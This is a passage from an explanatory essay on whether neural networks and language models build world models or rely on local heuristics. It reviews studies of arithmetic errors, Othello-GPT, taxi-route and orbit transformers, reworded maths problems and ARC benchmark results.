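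Small models still often fail to multiply numbers with only a few digits, and their errors offer clues about how they calculate. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five models on products of numbers with up to four digits. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right with two-digit numbers and 2.6% with three-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the true product by only 1.1% on average. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. This is what would happen if a model had the right position on the circle for T = 2 and the wrong one on the circle for T = 5. But the parity effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by intervening inside the model.

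*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that errors change as models grow. Small Qwen2.5 models did better on problems that appear in a text corpus, which suggests memorisation. Larger models' wrong answers were more often off by an exact multiple of ten, which the paper takes as a sign of something like long multiplication. However, a model that got the last digit right but estimated the size poorly would also be off by a multiple of ten, so these errors are consistent with both long multiplication and the kind of method Claude uses for addition.

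### Where local fits stop being a good description

As with modular addition, the sums most similar to 36 + 59 give the wrong last digit but roughly the right size. Claude's estimate of size resembles a local fit to these neighbouring sums, and so does the estimated carry in longer sums.

When Claude adds two-digit numbers, it calculates the last digit without using the tens digits, so it treats 36 + 59 the same as 86 + 19. This calculation is still a lookup table, but it is organised by the last digits of the two numbers, which are all that determine the last digit of the sum. People use such a table too, since schoolbook addition relies on memorised sums of single digits. The schoolbook method also has an exact rule for carrying, which works for any number of columns, whereas Claude uses an estimate instead. The network that learned multiplication from worked steps that were gradually removed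 came closer to the schoolbook method, because it kept running totals, but Bai and colleagues trained and tested it only on four-digit numbers.

With a fixed number of digits, a good enough estimate gives the same answers as the exact rule. Perfect scores on two-digit sums therefore can't show whether a model is estimating or applying the rule, but errors on borderline carries can.

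## Othello boards, city streets and planetary orbits

A sum contains everything needed to work out its answer, but a list of moves in a board game doesn't show the board, and a taxi's list of turns doesn't show the streets. A network that learns to continue such lists may be relying on shortcuts, or it may have built a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the system that produced them. Researchers can look for a world model by training networks on lists from systems they know completely.

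### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a player has to keep track of the whole board to know which moves are legal.

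*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its parameters started at random values, and it was given neither the board nor the rules. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves.

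They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's internal values. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of those values, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes that were small networks got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of systems built on language models, raises the objection that a network probe might be working out the board on its own.

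The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the internal values until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Those boards cannot have come up in training, though the individual lines of discs on them may well have.

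*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed the doubt about the probes. It found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The rules depend only on this distinction. Linear probes for it got up to 99.6% of squares right, and they compute only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out the board by itself. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the internal values in each layer was enough to change a square, and the predictions then averaged 0.10 errors.

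### Many local rules for one board

These experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves, but they don't show how it works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a training programme run by Nanda, concludes that it probably uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule wrongly applies even when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, so later layers have to correct the result.

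The network identifies legal moves in a similar way. Single neurons in layers 4 to 6 almost perfectly detect about 75% of the 1,036 disc arrangements that can make a move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early on.

The evidence therefore supports a world model of the board but not of the rules. The network represents the state of each square, and changing that representation changes the moves it predicts, which a collection of unconnected local fits would not explain. But the network doesn't seem to apply one rule for trapping discs to every line. It has rules for particular squares, so it would have no rules to apply on a larger board, just as the addition networks had no entry for 500.

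Commenters on the report thought this was a harsh standard. A person updates the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers cannot make up to 60 updates in sequence. Even a short program for checking moves would look like many local checks if all its steps ran at once. That is a good reason not to treat local checks as proof that an algorithm is missing. This argument doesn't explain why some rules are sometimes wrong, although rough guesses that later layers correct may be close to the best that eight layers can do.

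Nanda and his co-authors had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network's predictions of legal moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so the network apparently uses that representation alongside methods that don't need the whole board.

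Singh, Wen and colleagues tested the local rules more systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well, and the network stayed accurate when the trees replaced those neurons. For squares away from the centre, disabling the neurons for one arrangement of discs almost eliminated the probability of the matching move in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different arrangement made the same move legal. The neurons evidently do what the trees describe, but other parts of the network usually keep the move's probability from falling close to zero. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from one move to the next. These are not local rules, so "bag of heuristics"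 is an incomplete description of the network.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

High accuracy at predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. Picking a column at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

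They therefore tested longer sequences, using taxi trips on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them. One transformer trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, a second on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks. All three nearly always predicted a possible turn, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

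The main test compared two routes to the same corner, both heading for the same destination. The possible continuations from that corner don't depend on how the taxi got there. Vafa and colleagues looked for continuations that a model accepted after one route but not the other, counting a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn a probability above 1%. A model with a perfect map would score 100%. The model trained on shortest routes scored 10%, the one trained on altered routes scored 5%, and the one trained on random walks scored 50%.

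They also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's trips, adding nonexistent streets only when a trip could not fit the real ones. The map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they instead used correct trips and added random errors at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with randomly chosen legal ones. The table shows the share of trips that were still valid.

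| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

When the detours were always the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's score at 75% fell further, to 51%.

The shortest-route model's training data contained no trips that left the shortest route, so even one detour took the model outside that data. More parameters and more of the same kind of data didn't fix this. The model trained on altered routes had about 17 times as many parameters and more than ten times as many training trips, yet only 3% of its trips were valid with a 10% chance of detours. The random-walk model was the same size as the altered-route model, but its training trips took random routes all over the city.

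The training data also mattered in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested both versions of Othello-GPT, which have the same design and objective, on different openings that lead to the same board. The version trained on random games treated them alike, while the championship version usually did not. When moves were forced, the random-game version still played nearly perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately. The difference could come from variety, since championship players avoid many legal positions, or from quantity, since there were far fewer championship games.

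### The map inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map". Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a fairly accurate map inside the random-walk model.

The model had a distinct pattern of internal values for nearly every intersection, and the researchers could read the taxi's position from it. When they replaced the current pattern with that of an intersection next to the destination, the model could make the move from that intersection to the destination. This worked on at least one trip for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To check the streets, they inserted an intersection's pattern, fed in a move and looked for the pattern that grew most. This was the pattern of the correct next intersection for 77% of streets, and the correct one was in the top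 five for 93%. The resulting map is imperfect but far less tangled than the reconstruction. The model also had a separate set of values for the direction of the destination. Without them, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The impossible streets appeared because the model lost track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their patterns overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model can then make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Most of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The signal became especially weak after 60 or more moves when the destination was still at least 20 moves away. Such situations made up 0.1% of those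 in ordinary trips but 5.4% of those in a rerun of the trips used for the reconstructed map. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

Beckmann and colleagues also explain the model's low score on routes to the same corner. The model represented the correct shared corner in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 on which it failed the test. It failed later, on long continuations of the kind where the position signal weakens.

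A model can therefore represent a state correctly and still use it unreliably. A probe can fail to detect the unreliable use, and in a test of the model's answers it can look like a faulty representation. This model had assembled most of the pieces of its map from separate trips, whereas Wentworth pictured a language model as holding pieces that it never assembles. Its accuracy still dropped outside the training range, as the case against scale predicts, but for a different reason. The detailed account covers only the best of the three models, and those trained on shortest routes may have no coherent map.

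### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A street map is a list of facts with no formula behind it, whereas planets do follow a formula. The gravitational force between a sun and a planet is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. The model predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly. To test whether it had also learned about forces, they trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. A network that already computed forces should learn to do this from a few examples. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points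 in our solar system, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in about 9,000 systems. They applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers, to its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance. They infer that the model relies on piecemeal heuristics instead of one law.

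The odd formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Symbolic regression returns some formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, and different noise gives different formulas. Recovering Newton's formula would not have shown that the model had learned the law either. When Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a nearest-neighbour method, which only interpolates, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The experiment does show that the force was hard to obtain from whatever the transformer had learned.

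In the same study, Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello models of another design, Mamba, to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves. A statistical test showed a similar tendency in transformers. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this tendency to the training objective, which directly favours whatever helps to predict the next move.

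Even so, learning to predict moves helped a lot with new questions about the board. After further training, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random values. This is hard to explain if the first transformer had learned only which moves were legal.

### Changing the training until the force appears

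In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the orbit experiment step by step until a transformer represented the force. They began with the rounding. The original model received the 7,000 values as unrelated symbols and had to learn which were close together. It learned this only roughly, which made distances unreliable. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, adding more data helped less and less, and giving each symbol a longer list of numbers hardly helped, but using 128 symbols instead of 7,000 helped greatly.

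Liu and colleagues then replaced the symbols with continuous coordinates. Small errors built up, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers therefore added noise to the training positions, which taught the network to recover from errors. After that, it predicted orbits well but still did not represent the force precisely.

The last change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. Over a short interval Δt,

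next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a·Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which gravity determines. A network that sees only two positions must get the acceleration from the current distance and direction of the sun. With this limit, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly, scoring about 0.999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. With 100 past positions the score was about 0.9, but the probe could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. That network was apparently fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it, which is closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's.

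The ellipse gave better predictions, because noise in any one position matters less when there are 100 of them. Lowering the loss therefore favoured the ellipse over the force law, and more training of the same kind would not push the network towards the force law. An ellipse is still a compact rule rather than a collection of local fits, but it would not help predict the motion of a planet with two suns.

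The success with two positions also has limits. All the simulated suns had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. By the formula above, the acceleration is little more than a correct prediction rearranged, so a probe's ability to find it isn't very surprising. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't alter the network's internal representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. They expect a network that represents forces to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

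### From small models to large ones

These failures had several causes, and none of the failures shows that transformers in general cannot learn a world model. The shortest-route model lacked variety in its data, the Othello models only had to predict legal moves, and the orbit model received coordinates in a form that hid which ones were close together. Large language models differ in all these respects. Their training text includes Newton's law and many descriptions of Manhattan, although it covers few systems as thoroughly as 20 million games cover Othello.

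Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on text didn't help, and it often hurt when games were scarce. With 2,000 games, Llama-2 predicted illegal moves 75% of the time if it had first been trained on text and 57% if it had not. With 20,000 games, larger versions of the models made fewer errors than smaller ones. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, even those trained on the full set had error rates of about 3% to 6%. At the one-move error rate, two moves should go wrong only about 0.2% of the time, so a model that can find the next legal move doesn't necessarily track the game reliably.

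The evidence from general-purpose language models is less direct. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that projected a map of the world from a language model's internal values. That result doesn't show whether the model uses the map to answer questions.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper also tested eight language models on puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined every seat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each. It scored 21% on this test, the same one used for taxi routes to the same corner. The best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 53%, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored 21%. Llama-3 scored 18% with 8 billion parameters and 25% with 70 billion. The larger model did better in both families, but two pairs are too few to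 show a trend. The taxi model also did badly on this test even though it represented the right corner, so we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-4 lost track of the possible arrangements or failed to use them.

The 2025 orbit study also tested three reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, with the strength of the gravitational force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest without being told what the numbers measured. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably didn't recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

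## Reworded problems and unfamiliar puzzles

The reasoning models in the orbit test failed to apply a familiar law to unlabelled numbers. Someone who has grasped a concept should recognise it when it is described differently, so researchers change the wording or size of a problem, keep its structure the same, and see whether a model still solves it. Language models often failed such tests in 2024 and 2025. Newer models can solve puzzles that seemed too hard then, and the dispute is now about what their scores measure.

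### School problems with new names and numbers

Developers have often compared models on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions. They showed 25 models eight solved examples and had them write out their steps. Across the 50 tests, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 apart. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, though for GPT-4o the difference was negligible.

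Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original questions had leaked into the training text. They also hypothesize that models match each question to similar ones from training and copy the steps. They argue that the results of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary this much.

The spread alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose a pupil knows the method but slips on a random fifth of the questions. On a 100-question test, the standard deviation of the pupil's score would be √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, and over 50 tests the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The higher scores on the original questions are better evidence, since random slips would be just as common on those questions.

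The researchers also made questions longer. One asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute drops after ten minutes. They added a second price drop and then a discount, and accuracy fell faster with each addition. If models slipped at a constant rate per step, each extra step would lower accuracy slightly less than the one before, so this result is harder to explain as carelessness. However, an added clause can require more than one extra step.

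Accuracy fell most when a clause irrelevant to the answer was added to the question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On questions like this, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview's fell significantly. Putting eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause in the prompt made little difference to some models, though a few weaker ones improved a lot.

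School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model that uses every number will usually be right. The kiwi question is one of the few that expose this shortcut. The irrelevant clause therefore gives clearer evidence of heuristics in 2024 models than the other two changes do.

### Puzzles of growing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that researchers can enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy collapsed and they wrote less reasoning. Accuracy collapsed at a similar size even when the prompt included the algorithm. The paper concluded that reasoning models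 have trouble carrying out logical steps, even when they are given the steps.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which appeared the same month, objected that the models had to write out every move, 32,767 of them for 15 disks. In a preliminary test it asked for a program that prints the moves instead, and Claude Opus 4, o3 and two other models did this with very high accuracy. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the versions the models faced have no solution, a plain mistake in the design.

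Small error rates compound over many steps, as they do in long additions. A model that gets each Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle with 7 disks (127 moves) on 88% of attempts, with 10 disks (1,023 moves) on 36%, and with 15 disks almost never.

The Apple researchers replied that Checker Jumping, in which two sets of checkers swap sides along a row, takes fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi, yet the models failed at it sooner. The critics argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Hanoi move is trivial to choose, while a shorter puzzle may require a search. But the models still failed at Checker Jumping when the prompt contained the algorithm, which removed the need to search. The Hanoi program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model might recall it. The objections greatly weaken the evidence from the Tower of Hanoi and the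 unsolvable River Crossing items, but the Checker Jumping result still holds.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued in 2019 that tests of this kind measure the wrong thing. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a given task, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a different one. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience. Put in terms of the case against scale, a dense enough set of local fits can provide a skill but does not yet cover a new kind of task.

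Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to provide such tasks. Each puzzle has its own rule for changing a coloured grid. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after the change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so reading more text should give little advantage. Chollet also kept some puzzles private.

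The best entry in a 2024 contest solved about 54% of a private set of puzzles. Soon afterwards, an early version of o3 scored 76% on a similar set at low effort and 88% at high effort. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough".

### Right answers and intended rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked models to state their rules. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models received the grids as digits, one for each colour, and could run Python code. The researchers then judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with all the examples, or wrong.

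One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the arbitrary digit assigned to each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its surrounding box.

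The researchers compared these rules with rules that people had written for an earlier study. The last four columns of the table divide up each solver's correct answers.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
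| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The size of this gap depends partly on the human rules that nobody could classify. Across all the puzzles, o3 gave the right answer with the intended rule on 55%, and people did so on at least 54%. If the unclassified rules were like the others, the human figure would be about 67%. People also saw pictures instead of digits, so they had no colour codes to exploit.

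o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. This is the Rashomon effect on a small scale, since several rules fit the same few examples and only some of them hold for the next grid. A stated rule may differ from the method a model used, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 did, but in this study more than 90% of the answers matched the rule that came with them.

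Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the puzzles as pictures, it often misread them. It produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time.

They later replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and ?. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65%, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 set it fell from 23% to 15%. The change leaves every puzzle's rule intact, so it should hardly affect a model that had learned only the rules. GPT-5.2 had therefore probably adapted to the usual digits during training.

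In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) checked whether newer models apply a rule consistently. They wrote a generator for ConceptARC-style puzzles and gave several open models 1,600 new ones, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved all ten grids in only 23% of the puzzles, and some but not all in another 70%. These partial successes could come from copying errors, or from rules that only sometimes give the same answer as the intended one.

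The researchers found signs of shared structure inside the same model when they compared its internal values after it had read the examples for each puzzle. These values tended to be closer for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for puzzles that required different ones. This held in 73% of comparisons at the best layer, against 50% by chance, and in 72% when the puzzles compared also looked alike. The model had evidently learned something about the operations beyond how the puzzles look. Mondorf and colleagues did not alter these values, so they can't say whether the model uses them to solve the puzzles.

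### From 3% to 95.8%, and on to games

Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, in March 2025, and in a paper that May they reported that o3 scored 3%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that by early 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 68.8%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

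By then ARC Prize had replaced static puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019, intended to test exploration, planning and memory. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this count includes actions spent learning the game as well as those spent winning it. A low score can therefore mean either that a model failed or that it succeeded but took far more actions than a person.

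People could solve every game when the test came out in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1%. By early September, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard set-up and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%. With a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports.

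The set-up matters because it determines what a model remembers. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the effect of these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels with the changes. Some of the early failures therefore came from lost memory rather than an inability to work out the rules.

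ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares that model with about 500 members of the public. On the adapted set-up, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but this was wrong by its own measure.

As a result, Chollet now says that progress is twice as fast as he predicted and expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, Pixel Magazine reports. ARC Prize still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

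### What could have raised the scores

One possibility is denser training coverage, since a developer can train on thousands of similar puzzles even when the test puzzles are private. In a February 2026 post quoted by a Hacker News commenter, Chollet expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. He said scores would rise fast "if big labs start directly targeting the benchmark", as they had with ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* suggests that most of the gains on the earlier sets came from huge amounts of artificial training data. The companies don't publish what they train on, so outsiders can't check. GPT-5.2's trouble with symbols is consistent with this explanation.

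Mondorf and colleagues measured the effect of coverage directly, in a transformer with only 18 million parameters that they trained from scratch on their own puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases. With 24 examples and the same network size, it did so in 58%, far more than any of the large models did with three. But more examples also rule out more wrong rules, so the improvement could come from finer local fits or from finding the right rule. The same program generated the training and test grids, so the test didn't go outside the training range.

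A longer search can also raise scores. The early o3 gained 12 points from extra computation alone. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It scores 13% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. This kind of search isn't the brute force that critics of scale have in mind, because it looks for a rule. But when a model succeeds through search, its score is little evidence of what it had learned beforehand.

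ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which penalizes blind trial and error, but a model can still test many ideas in its reasoning before it acts. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with no extra reasoning and 99.9% at a higher setting. The run without extra reasoning cost more in total, about $23,000 compared with $19,000, so the model had not used less computation, and its high score doesn't show that search hardly mattered.

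The best evidence that GPT-6 Astra worked out rules is in its notes. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. These notes are more informative than a later explanation because, on the standard set-up, they are all the model keeps from earlier moves. In a third set-up, where it could run code, the model wrote small programs for a maze with guards and patrols. One program predicted the state of the game and checked the prediction against what happened. A program that encodes a game's rules is the opposite of a piecewise approximation, though the model relied on its tools to produce this result.

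Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the notes as a vindication. But he said the key open question was how robust the ability is, and complained that little is known about how the system works.

A model may also rely on both coverage and rules. Guo and Liu trained transformers on half of the possible rules for a grid of cells, and the transformers could often infer rules from the other half after seeing a few boards. A model trained on thousands of games could similarly have learned how to find the rules of a new one. It would need dense coverage to learn that method, but would use the new game's structure to find each answer. Its limits would show in tasks unlike any of the games it trained on. Chollet has moved his tests toward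 such tasks each time models caught up, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention, where no goal is set in advance.

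## How people learn curves, arithmetic and physics

People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, but that doesn't show how. The main reply to the case against scale is that people also begin with local fits and find rules only later, if at all. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim by teaching people simple rules and studying their mistakes.

### Two forms of the reply

Hasson and colleagues note that each cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections between neurons. The whole brain has over 100 trillion, nearly 600 times the number of parameters in GPT-3. They argue that learning adjusts these connections to fit experience without searching for the rule behind it, much as natural selection fits animals to their surroundings without understanding the problem. As evidence, they point out that people are worse at recognising faces from ethnic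 groups they seldom see. They expect a face-recognition network trained only on Western faces to have the same weakness.

People also discover laws of nature and invent mathematics, which Hasson and colleagues attribute to System 2. They don't explain how System 2 works, but argue that it must grow out of the fitted connections of System 1 because there is "no other substrate" from which it could arise. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that System 2 works by local fitting, because anything else a brain does would also depend on its connections.

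In *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”*, Seth Herd, whose background is in computational cognitive neuroscience, describes understanding as a skill, something people do rather than have. Suppose someone has just heard of the platypus. They might picture one swimming, since it has webbed feet, and realise they don't know how big it is. If they picture a giant poisonous one, they might find it odd that they had never heard of it before and conclude that they probably have the size wrong. They then ask a question or change an assumption and try again. Herd thinks language models already have the basic abilities for this, at least in a limited form, because they can describe a situation in words and judge whether statements are consistent.

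Herd later called that essay out of date in a comment on *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, but kept its main idea. He agrees with Wentworth that models fail to make their local concepts consistent with the big picture, but he thinks people don't do this automatically either. They learn to, through habits so familiar that they hardly notice them. Text rarely describes these habits well, which may be why models lack them. Herd suspects that developers could add them fairly easily.

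In both versions, local fitting alone isn't understanding. Someone who could only blend remembered cases would never notice that their platypus was the wrong size. But in both, a system that starts with local fits can get beyond them. If this is right, the critics can be correct about how a model learned and still be wrong about what it can come to understand.

### Continuing a curve beyond the examples

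DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, gave 108 students much the same task that the sine network later failed. The students had to learn how the dose of an unknown substance affects a person's arousal. On each of 200 trials, they saw a dose between 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, predicted the arousal on a scale from 0 to 250, and then saw the correct value. One group learned a straight line, another an exponential curve that levels off, and the third an upside-down parabola:

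arousal = 210 − (dose − 50)²/12

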